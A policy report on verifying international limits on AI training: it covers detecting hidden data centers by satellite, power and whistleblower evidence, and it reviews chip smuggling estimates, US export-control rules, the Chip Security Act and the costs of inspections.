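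In arms control, *national technical means* are the satellites and other equipment that one state uses to monitor another from outside. The International Atomic Energy Agency also uses satellite images to check states' reports and plan its inspections, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024).

Satellites are especially useful during construction. Even low-resolution images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites show land clearing and new buildings, and archived images let an analyst look back at a site that nobody suspected at the time. Sharper images can show whether a finished building is in use. In Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA*, a profile of a site in Virginia, analysts saw colored smears on one building's cooling-tower fans and judged that the building was operating. Many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan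 blade appears in several places. Analysts can also use images to check an owner's claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found inconsistencies between company announcements and activity at sites in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and in Memphis, Tennessee.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that infrared images might pick out data centers because their temperature stays in a narrow range all day. Resolution has been a problem because thermal images from Landsat 8, an American satellite, have pixels 100 meters across, and a 10-megawatt data center can fit in about 2,000 square meters, a fifth of one pixel. At the 3.5-meter resolution that the company SatVu claims for its thermal images, according to DataCentreNews UK, the same building would cover about 160 pixels. Even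 a sharp thermal image doesn't show what is heating a building, though, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* warns that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers.

The best-documented public search is Epoch AI's catalog, which now covers 96 AI data centers with 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. The sites range from under 50 megawatts to more than 1,000. But the analysts usually start with a news report, a permit or a database entry. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that it will miss obscure sites and that many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power. The catalog therefore shows that analysts can confirm a large site once they have a lead, but it is much weaker evidence that they could find one without a lead.

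Secrecy alone is a poor reason to suspect a data center. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes a search for planned American sites, many of which belong to lawful companies that use holding companies to hide their plans for as long as possible. Meta, for example, used a holding company called Wildcat LLC.

### How detection weakens as sites shrink

Each method has a *smallest detectable site*, the size below which it cannot reliably distinguish a data center from other buildings or loads. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compared searches for sites of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100e, at first assuming that nobody was hiding them.

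A site with 100,000 H100e draws at least 100 megawatts. The Chester site is slightly smaller, with 88,000 H100e and 82 megawatts of computing equipment. A site this large needs a lot of cooling, a high-capacity grid connection and a long construction period, so there are several independent signs that it exists.

At 10,000 H100e, the cooling plant is the main clue. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and they usually serve much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a building of 2,000 square meters is therefore unusual enough to justify a closer look. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* profiles a somewhat larger site, with 16 megawatts of computing equipment and 20,000 H100e.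 Epoch AI's analysts could count 17 cooling units on the roof while the building was still under construction.

A site with 1,000 H100e needs only about one megawatt. Manufacturers' standard designs for this size use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that sit on the roof or beside the building. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same boxes, so the chillers do little to identify a data center. Electricity records don't help much either, because large hospitals and cold-storage warehouses also draw power day and night.

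Nothing visible from outside distinguishes a data center of 100 H100e, which fits in a 12-meter shipping container. Its outdoor cooling units look like ordinary commercial air conditioners, and 43 percent of American commercial buildings have packaged units of that kind. Its 100-kilowatt load is typical of a mid-size business with refrigeration.

Other instruments add little. Drones and aircraft can show details a few centimeters across, but only of the same ordinary exterior, and a state can refuse to let them fly over. Monitoring network traffic from outside reveals little because a training run's heavy traffic stays within the site. Seismic sensors have to be near the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a country. Koopmanschap and Barten give no size limits for these last two methods.

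Whether a limit of 10,000 H100e is good enough depends on what a site of that size could do. The times below are our own calculations, which assume that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and uses 40 percent of that capacity for useful training.

| Site | Koopmanschap and Barten's verdict without concealment | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | Detectable | 7 hours | 3 days |
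| 10,000 H100e | Mostly detectable | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 H100e | Much harder to detect | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100 H100e | Not detectable from outside | 290 days | 8 years |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could break that rule within a month, and a satellite search would probably miss it. The draft would also require monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s, which is about 1/600 of the smallest size a satellite search could detect. Another proposal, *A Narrow Path*, would prohibit clusters faster than 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 10,000 H100s. Satellite searches might be enough to enforce that limit if the owner put all the chips in one place.

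The detection limit is a limit on power and cooling, so the number of chips it corresponds to depends on their efficiency. Lake Mariner's equipment needs about 0.8 kilowatts per H100e, so an equally efficient 10-megawatt site would hold 12,500 H100e.

### Clymer's satellite-image classifier

The figure of 10,000 H100e is based largely on one experiment. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that decides whether a satellite image shows a data center. Buskirk had already trained classifiers for this task in *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery* (2016).

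Clymer's program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample. It missed all four of the smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

Four misses are too few to establish the size below which detection fails. A program that recognized half of all small data centers would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection might start to fail anywhere in that range. Ten megawatts is a plausible threshold mainly because cooling equipment changes at about that size, rather than because of the program's results.

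The perfect score above 10 megawatts is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many sites it covers. If there were 20, a program that misses one large site in seven would still have about a 5 percent chance of a perfect score. With 100 sites, a program that misses 3 percent would have about the same chance. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give a false alarm rate either, and without one nobody can say how much assurance the result provides.

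The paper lists its reliance on a single analysis among its limitations. It argues that one experiment can show that detection is possible at 10,000 H100e, but not that it is impossible below that size. Intelligence agencies may already do better with sharper images and other sources. But a program that recognizes a data center in a picture of a known site might do worse when it has to search a whole country.

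### Why most suspects would be innocent

Even a very accurate search produces mostly false alarms if hidden sites are rare enough. Suppose a country has *M* buildings that might be data centers, and *h* of them really are hidden ones. If a test flags a fraction *s* of the hidden sites and a fraction *f* of the innocent ones, then the share of flagged buildings that are really hidden data centers is

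*sh* / (*sh* + *f*(*M* − *h*))

Smaller data centers are far more numerous, so a search that includes them has many more candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low because it leaves out many corporate and Chinese facilities. The same source estimates 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A verifying body with a good register of declared data centers could exclude those from its search.

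A search would have to distinguish undeclared data centers from everything that resembles them. At 10 megawatts, that includes smelters, chip factories, paper mills, large hospital campuses and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 such mines in the United States, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts. At 0.1 megawatts, it includes mid-size commercial electricity customers, of which the United States alone has millions.

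Suppose that a country has 20 hidden sites, and that the test flags 90 percent of them and wrongly flags one innocent building in 1,000. These numbers are invented, as are the numbers of candidates in the table, although 2 million is in line with the "millions" of American customers.

| Size searched for | Candidate buildings | Hidden sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Share of flagged sites that are hidden data centers |
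|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 5,000 | 18 | 5 | 78% |
| 1 MW | 100,000 | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 0.1 MW | 2,000,000 | 18 | 2,000 | 0.9% |

At 10 megawatts, inspectors could visit all 23 flagged sites. At 0.1 megawatts, they would visit more than 100 innocent businesses for every hidden data center. For half of the flagged sites to be hidden data centers, the test would have to wrongly flag no more than about one building in 110,000. The table also makes the optimistic assumption that the test works equally well at every size.

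A second test helps if it makes different mistakes, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with electricity records. If the two tests were equally accurate and their errors were unrelated, only about two innocent sites would fail both, along with 16 of the 20 hidden ones. But the errors are probably related. A refrigerated warehouse has both large cooling units and a steady electricity load, so it might well fail both tests. If a fifth of the 2,000 innocent buildings that failed the first test also failed the second, 400 would remain.

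One disadvantage of small sites is that their owner needs many of them to get a useful amount of computing power. Running 10,000 H100s in groups of 100 takes 100 sites. The test in the example would flag 90 of these along with the 2,000 innocent buildings. If inspectors visited 50 flagged sites at random, they would have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one of the owner's sites. That again assumes a test that works at 100 H100e, and Koopmanschap and Barten found no external sign on which to base one.

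### When the owner is hiding the site

All these estimates are weaker if the owner tries to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a search then can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. Concealment might make the smallest detectable site up to ten times larger, but this is very uncertain because they did not study concealment in depth. They think an owner could easily defeat checks of electricity records, whatever the site's size.

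The number of untraced chips limits how large a hidden site could be. Koopmanschap and Barten put that number at roughly a million, which is too high to be reassuring. A site with a million H100s would draw about a gigawatt, as much as the largest AI data center in Epoch AI's catalog, so power and cooling would usually expose a site long before its owner ran out of chips.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme case in detail: a state trying to hide a site with 100,000 H100e on the seabed. It concludes that the site might remain completely hidden while operating. Infrared satellites would rarely detect the heat, and sound picked up by underwater microphones would be hard to attribute to a data center. The most recognizable part of the sound is a hum from the transformers at twice the frequency of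 the electricity supply, but ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce the same hum.

A data center on the seabed is much easier to detect while it is being built or repaired. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables the site would need. Satellites can track these ships and watch the shipyards able to build the hulls. Teague and colleagues judge the seabed a much harder place to hide a data center than land, and think a state would choose it only if secrecy mattered more than cost or speed.

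Watching for construction and repair is useful on land too, because large training runs need a lot of attention. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 H100s would have one about every half hour. Many hardware faults require someone to replace or reconnect a part by hand, so a large hidden site needs technicians, spare parts and regular deliveries, each of which gives the verifying body another chance to learn about the site.

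### Whistleblowers

People can report things that satellites cannot see, such as which chips are in a building and what they are being used for. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include protection for whistleblowers.

If each of *m* people who know about a site has a probability *q* of reporting it within a year, and they decide independently, the probability of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*. With *q* at 1 percent (an invented figure), 200 insiders give an 87 percent chance of a report, but 20 give only 18 percent. Small sites, which fewer people know about, are therefore harder to discover through insiders as well as through images. In practice, insiders don't decide independently, because a government that frightens one of them into silence probably frightens them all.

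Splitting the chips among many sites involves more people who could reveal them. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, considers a secret network with tens of thousands of small installations. Technicians would have to visit each one to set it up and maintain it, and MIRI argues that nobody could guarantee they would all keep quiet.

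A verifying body can make reports more likely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure channels, including anonymous ones, and interviews with researchers and officials who would be likely to know of a secret project. The draft treaty mentions possibly paying whistleblowers, but notes that other states may see this as paying citizens to betray their country. It also suggests that insiders may come forward because they fear what the project could produce. That motive seems real, but a verifying body can't count on it, since whoever runs a secret project would presumably choose people who believe in it.

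### Purchases and financial records

A hidden data center needs transformers, switchgear, chillers and networking equipment as well as AI chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that the public statements and private documents of companies that supply this equipment could reveal undeclared sites. Many of these suppliers sell across borders, so another government may be able to obtain their records without asking the host government. Customs data can show where key components went, and bank records can show who paid for them.

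These records are most useful when a purchase doesn't match the buyer's known facilities. A company that buys 10 megawatts of chillers but has no factory or declared data center should be asked what they are for. The method works less well in a country that makes its own electrical and cooling equipment, because fewer of the records are held abroad.

Financial and human evidence can make a search useful despite a high false alarm rate. In the example above, a building flagged at 0.1 megawatts had only a 0.9 percent chance of being a hidden data center. Suppose investigators find that its tenant has bought suitable electrical equipment, and that such purchases are ten times as common among hidden data centers as among innocent businesses. The chance rises to about 8 percent. If an insider then names the address, and such a tip is 100 times as likely for a real site as for an innocent one,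 the chance rises to 90 percent. These ratios are invented, and the calculation requires the clues to be independent, because a tip from someone who had only heard about the purchases would add almost nothing.

### Challenge inspections

Ninety percent is a good reason to visit a site, but it doesn't prove a violation. A challenge inspection lets the verifying body, or another party to the agreement, demand short-notice access to a site the host has not declared. The draft treaty calls this one of its critical functions, and six of the eight proposals include it.

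Once inside, inspectors can resolve questions that images leave open. They can check whether the building contains servers, whether the servers hold AI chips or ordinary processors, and whether the chips' serial numbers appear in the register. They can then test the chips as they would at a declared site. If they find a room full of working, unregistered H100s, other governments can assess that evidence without trusting a classifier or an anonymous source.

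Some hidden chips may be at sites the verifying body already visits. Baker proposes "undeclared item inspections" of areas reported to contain no chips, and satellite monitoring for construction the operator has not reported. Inspectors could also compare the building with its plans to look for rooms the operator has left out.

Getting the host's consent is the hard part, because a state may reasonably worry that a rival will use challenge inspections to get into military or commercial sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host's consent, could approve search warrants. The judge would need to see evidence, but intelligence agencies may not want to reveal how they obtained it. A purchase record or a commercial satellite image is often easier to present than intelligence from a secret source, even if it is weaker evidence.

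Inspecting quickly matters most for small sites. The owner of a 10-megawatt data center can't remove 1,250 eight-chip servers, a cooling plant and a substation in a day or two without leaving traces. But the owner of a 100-chip site might clear it before a judge has ruled on the inspection request, so an empty room is only weak evidence that the chips were never there. Inspectors can be much more confident that a building never held a large data center if it is empty and has no cooling plant or heavy electrical connection.

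## What can export controls still do?

Unlike challenge inspections, export controls don't need the consent of the country they target, because a government applies them to its own companies and to anyone abroad who handles their products. The US Commerce Department can refuse a license for a shipment of chips even if the chips' keys have been compromised.

Export controls still work on chips that have not yet crossed a border or changed hands, but can do little about chips already delivered. They also had large gaps before any compromise of the chips' built-in controls, since smugglers probably brought the equivalent of several hundred thousand H100s into China by the end of 2025.

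### What the controls reach

US rules cover exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between owners within a country. The table shows what these rules allow the government to do after a compromise. Some of the limits in the table are inferred.

| What someone wants | What the government can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Refuse a license or attach conditions | A front company can pose as the buyer |
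| Chips that another foreign company owns | Require a license for the resale | Officials may never hear of the sale |
| Replacement parts and repairs | Forbid suppliers to provide them | Chips fail slowly |
| Firmware updates and technical support | Forbid the manufacturer to provide them | Old software keeps working, and a thief with the signing key can write new firmware |
| Rented computing | Require a license for data centers that serve certain customers | A customer can hide who owns it |
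| Continued use of chips already installed | Very little, unless the use changes | Nobody can take the chips back from abroad |

Cutting off replacement parts would take years to have much effect. If 5 percent of chips fail each year, the hypothetical rate used above for repairs, an owner with 10,000 H100s and no spares would still have about 8,600 working chips after three years.

BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, has so far made little use of that option. In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, it confirmed that the license requirement for advanced chips also applies to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). But until further notice, bona fide data centers may keep using and servicing the chips they hold, according to Sandler, Travis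 & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026).

### From the license to the courtroom

Enforcement is a chain of five steps, and each has a record from before any compromise.

1. **License.** The exporter tells BIS what it wants to ship and to whom, and BIS can refuse or set conditions. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) allowed some sales to China on condition that an independent laboratory tested every shipment and that the buyer screened its remote users. Shipments of a product to China and Macau also couldn't exceed half of what the seller shipped to American customers.
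2. **End-user check.** The seller and BIS ask who will use the chips and who owns that company. False papers can defeat this step, as in Lenovo's sale to Hao Global. Epoch AI reports that, according to a plea deal, 1,776 of those chips are believed to have reached China.
3. **Post-shipment visit.** Officials or the seller's staff go to see whether the chips arrived. A broker who calls himself William arranged a $120 million order that was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia. Epoch AI still counts the 2,400 chips as diverted.
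4. **Listing.** BIS puts offenders on a trade blacklist, which warns every supplier at once. It listed Megaspeed in November 2026, roughly two years after the Commerce Department opened its inquiry.
5. **Prosecution.** This takes longest. In the Supermicro case, the servers allegedly went to China in 2024 and 2025, and the first trial is due in March 2027.

As far as the public record shows, none of these cases depended on a signature from a chip. Investigators and reporters used invoices, customs data, photographs, camera footage and human sources. Nvidia did not start requiring customers to use Fleet Intelligence until November 2026, and then only some of them.

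The amount of smuggling through 2025 is a fair guide to how well export controls would work after the chips' built-in controls are broken, though the rules have since become stricter and smugglers may have become more skillful.

### How many chips got through

The most detailed estimate comes from Epoch AI, which in April 2026 put the total smuggled to China through 2025 at 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It covers only chips that physically entered China, not chips elsewhere that Chinese users rent. Every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total both from chips leaving the supply chain and from chips reaching Chinese users.

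The diversion route starts with public allegations. Epoch AI lists 12 cases from indictments and news reports, with about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100e between them. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases alone make up 89 percent of that computing power, and no court had ruled on either when the estimate appeared. The model reduces the total for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then increases it to allow for smuggling that nobody noticed. In simplified form,

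*S* = *Aq*/*d*

where *S* is the amount smuggled, *A* the amount alleged, *q* the fraction of *A* that really reached China, and *d* the detection rate, meaning the fraction of smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI draws these values at random many times and gets a median of about 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimates the detection rate for chip smuggling at a median of 25 percent, with an interval of 10 to 80 percent (a footnote gives the upper end as 60 percent). The estimate is a judgment based partly on detection rates for other offenses, including 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also reveals the earlier shipments.

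Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. A median of 530,000 H100e with a 25 percent detection rate implies *q* is about 0.47 (a rough calculation, since medians from a simulation don't combine exactly). If *q* stays at 0.47, an 80 percent detection rate gives 166,000 H100e and a 10 percent rate gives 1.3 million, a range that covers nearly the whole published interval.

The resale route multiplies the number of vendors in China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells, without using the detection rate. For 2024, the assumed ranges are 38 to 150 vendors and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor a year. The vendor range is in line with newspaper reports, which found between 70 and 100. The estimate also includes chips that users import without a broker. Its median is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

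This could be used to check the detection rate. If the 700,000 figure is right and *q* is still 0.47, about 19 percent of smuggling has been detected, which is close to the assumed 25 percent. But the ends of the resale interval correspond to 58 and 6 percent, so the check doesn't narrow the detection rate much.

Epoch AI averages the estimates from the two routes, giving more weight to diversion. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure, because averaging two distributions with a few very high values pushes the median up.

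There are two other public estimates. Grunewald and Fist of CNAS covered 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, extended their figure to 2025. The table uses the numbers that Epoch AI gives for comparison.

| Estimate | Years covered | Chips | H100e | 90% interval, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
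| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more of the newer chips. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and the resale half of the newest estimate uses CNAS's method and some of its numbers. An error in the original vendor estimates would therefore affect all three.

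Nvidia says that diversion of its chips is negligible. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as negligible, since 660,000 H100 equivalents is about 3 percent of the world's computing stock but roughly a third of China's. The site visits Nvidia has cited don't show that diversion is negligible, because the visits to Megaspeed did not cover everything Megaspeed had imported.

The record of export controls gives little assurance that chips haven't been smuggled. If the estimated detection rate is right, about a quarter of smuggled computing power is eventually detected, often after the chips have reached China. The estimate doesn't include a time limit for detection or a false alarm rate. The controls did have some effect, though. Epoch AI says that smuggled chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and buyers wouldn't pay that much if they could easily get the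 chips legally.

### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy restricted chips could rent them in a third country, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. A location check would not have caught this even if no keys had been compromised, because it would have correctly placed a chip rented in Malaysia in Malaysia.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts such rentals. A supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the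 number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000 and the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure.

A customer can still do substantial training below that limit. On the assumptions used above for hidden sites, 750 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 39 days. Data centers that share work count as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting a single training run between two connected buildings.

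The rule also applies to some chips delivered long ago. If a foreign data center later starts renting installed chips to a restricted customer above the limit, it needs authorization from BIS, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a license.

All this depends on knowing who the customers are, which requires looking at contracts and company ownership. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that if a data center refuses to provide information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, which gives the supplier a strong reason not to ship. The exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, will be harder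 to police, because somebody has to confirm that the rented chips run nothing else.

The same rule requires a license for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS describes as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". American-owned buyers are exempt, but their suppliers must report the shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. A foreign cloud company importing chips into Malaysia, as Megaspeed did, would now need a supplier with a license, so BIS could ask about warehouses and customers before the chips left.

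The restriction on rentals may not survive a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that companies providing only computing capacity fall outside the export rules, because they send the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. The license requirement for physical shipments to the five countries doesn't raise the same question.

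### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is usually described as a bill to track chips, but it would also accept evidence that doesn't come from a chip. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out its terms as of June. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data center chips that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. Any of the following could qualify:

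- regular audits or inventories at the chip's approved destination
- regular statements that all chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another organization that the department considers reliable
- a location check through a trusted landmark server
- another method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

(The bill calls the statements "attestations", but they come from a company's managers and not from a chip.)

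If the department relied on location checks and someone stole the root key, the checks would no longer prove anything. A law that accepted only electronic tracking would still require exporters to use them. Under this bill, the department could require audits instead, without a new law from Congress. It could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might demand audits from a new cloud company in Malaysia and accept statements from an established American one.

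The change would still take time if the department hadn't prepared for it. The bill ties the requirement to recommendations that the department must send to Congress within 210 days, and the department would have to rewrite any regulations that mentioned only location checks. It should therefore include audits in the first version of the regulations, along with a rule on when they replace the electronic checks.

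The alleged use of dummy servers in the Supermicro case is a reason to test a random sample in every audit. A manager's statement about inventory can't reveal missing chips by itself. Its main value is probably legal, because prosecutors may find it easier to prove that the manager lied than to prove who moved the chips.

The bill would also let the department record each exported chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. This record would be close to the register described above. The department could require companies to report failed checks and signs of tampering too. But the bill doesn't direct the department to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The requirement for a security mechanism would apply when a chip is exported or changes hands, so it would mostly not cover chips already installed abroad.

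Staff could be the tightest constraint. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that an earlier version of the Chip Security Act would add work for ten full-time employees at BIS (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). They would write regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Site visits aren't on that list, so exporters or existing BIS staff would presumably have to do the audits. If all ten employees only tested chips, at Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per person per year, they could do about 66 inspections a year with 150 checks each.

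Paid informants could make up for some of the shortage. In May 2026, the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected because of their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill then went to the House of Representatives.

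By early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it and two other chip export bills in the annual defense bill. Eastland's sources, unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, also said the bills had changed little. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. If the final text keeps the one-year deadline, exporters may not have to comply until around the end of 2027.

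### Inspection as the price of new chips

A government can't search a foreign data center without permission, but it can make the next chip shipment conditional on inspections. Export controls could therefore have some influence over chips already exported, because an owner who wants new ones would have to show where the earlier ones are. The owner would presumably agree if it valued the new chips more than keeping that information secret.

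The November rule already works this way for customer records, since a data center that won't share them risks losing its supply. BIS could do the same for physical inspections by making them a condition of a license. The rule also puts pressure on governments, because BIS will consider import restrictions and new license requirements for countries that tolerate evasion. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister had already said data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. A verifying body would need those figures to draw up a chip balance and check power readings.

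The threat of losing future chip supply works best on a company that wants to keep growing. A front company may plan to order only once, so the threat hardly matters to it. If it diverts $100 million worth of chips and resells them for 1.5 to 2 times what it paid, it gains $50 million to $100 million before other costs.

Delivering chips in stages would limit how many could be diverted. A supplier with an order for 50,000 chips could send 5,000 and wait for inspectors to test a random sample before sending more. If 100 of the 5,000 were missing, checking about 150 would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. A front company could then divert at most one batch before the supplier stopped shipping. Inspectors would have to include earlier batches in each new sample, because an owner could otherwise wait for the next delivery and then move the old chips.

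The threat is much weaker against China itself, partly because the United States has already carried out most of it. According to Eastland, Nvidia has stopped selling China the H200, the most advanced chip it was allowed to sell there, and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. It still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the two other bills, would block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. During that time, American negotiators couldn't offer those chips in return for inspections unless Congress made an exception.

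China's own chip production weakens the threat further. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100e through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. About 220,000 of that came from the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, so Chinese factories can have supplied at most about a million (calculated here). Buyers were still paying a premium for smuggled Nvidia chips, though, which suggests that Chinese ones were not yet good or plentiful enough to replace them. The Chinese government may care less than these buyers about getting Nvidia chips. It restricted H20 imports itself after the United States allowed sales again in July 2025, and it won't accept inspectors to get chips that it turns away.

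The Match Act, the third bill, aims to slow foreign chip production by restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China, although negotiators have replaced its ban on servicing existing machines with a requirement for US permission. Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department waive the act's requirements if tracking burdened American companies too heavily and enough foreign chips were available without tracking. If Chinese chips become plentiful abroad, a Malaysian operator that objects to inspectors could buy those instead, and withholding Nvidia's chips would put much less pressure on the operator.

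## What would the fallback cost?

Inspections cost money whether an operator accepts them willingly or only to get new chips. The verifying body has to pay staff and buy equipment. The operator loses computing time while inspectors have its servers open, and it risks exposing secrets. A faulty test may also cast suspicion on an honest operator, which can harm the operator more than the inspection did.

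There seems to be no published budget for such a program. The estimate below, for 300 large sites visited four times a year, is $130 million to $2.4 billion a year for the verifying body. Even the high figure is less than 1 percent of the chips' purchase price.

### The cheapest method fails first

The lowest published figure is from IAPS, which estimates that a software-only location check would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. The cost depends heavily on the number of landmark servers. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, puts that number at 39 to 500. If each server cost $5,000 a year to rent and maintain (an invented figure), 39 would cost about $200,000 a year and 500 would cost $2.5 million, so the IAPS estimate fits a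 small network better than a large one.

It also seems to cover only the check, not any investigation of what the check finds. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, argues that drawing useful conclusions from chip locations would take vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation.

CBO, the budget office of the US Congress, expects the Chip Security Act to require ten additional federal employees at an average cost of $240,000 each a year, or $12 million in total over 2026–2031. This covers government spending only. CBO doesn't count what exporters would spend to meet new license conditions, because they were never legally entitled to a license. Companies that need no license would have to supply information on request, which CBO expects to cost them less than $214 million a year. That figure is a legal reporting threshold,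 so the real cost could be far lower. The June text of the bill (House Rules Committee, 2026) would have the Commerce Department analyze the potential costs of the security mechanisms.

In a September 2026 study, CSET compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several ways of locating chips electronically. Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of the study's authors, Jacob Feldgoise, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Only physical inspections and timed location checks met all the study's criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would find. In the simulations, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than location checks.

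Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that CSET found location checks to be the cheapest of the options in the Chip Security Act, which also include audits and sworn statements. But the methods Feldgoise lists don't include sworn statements, so the ranking is probably of little use for judging their cost.

CSET's ranking holds only while the chips' keys are secret. If the keys are stolen, physical inspection is better value because it still detects missing chips.

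A regulator who saves money on the location check is more likely to need the fallback, because the cheapest version may also be the first to fail. R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the bill, reports that CSET considered signing replies in software, firmware or hardware. Software was the least expensive and least secure option. Hardware was the most secure but can't help with chips already in use, so CSET recommended firmware as a compromise.

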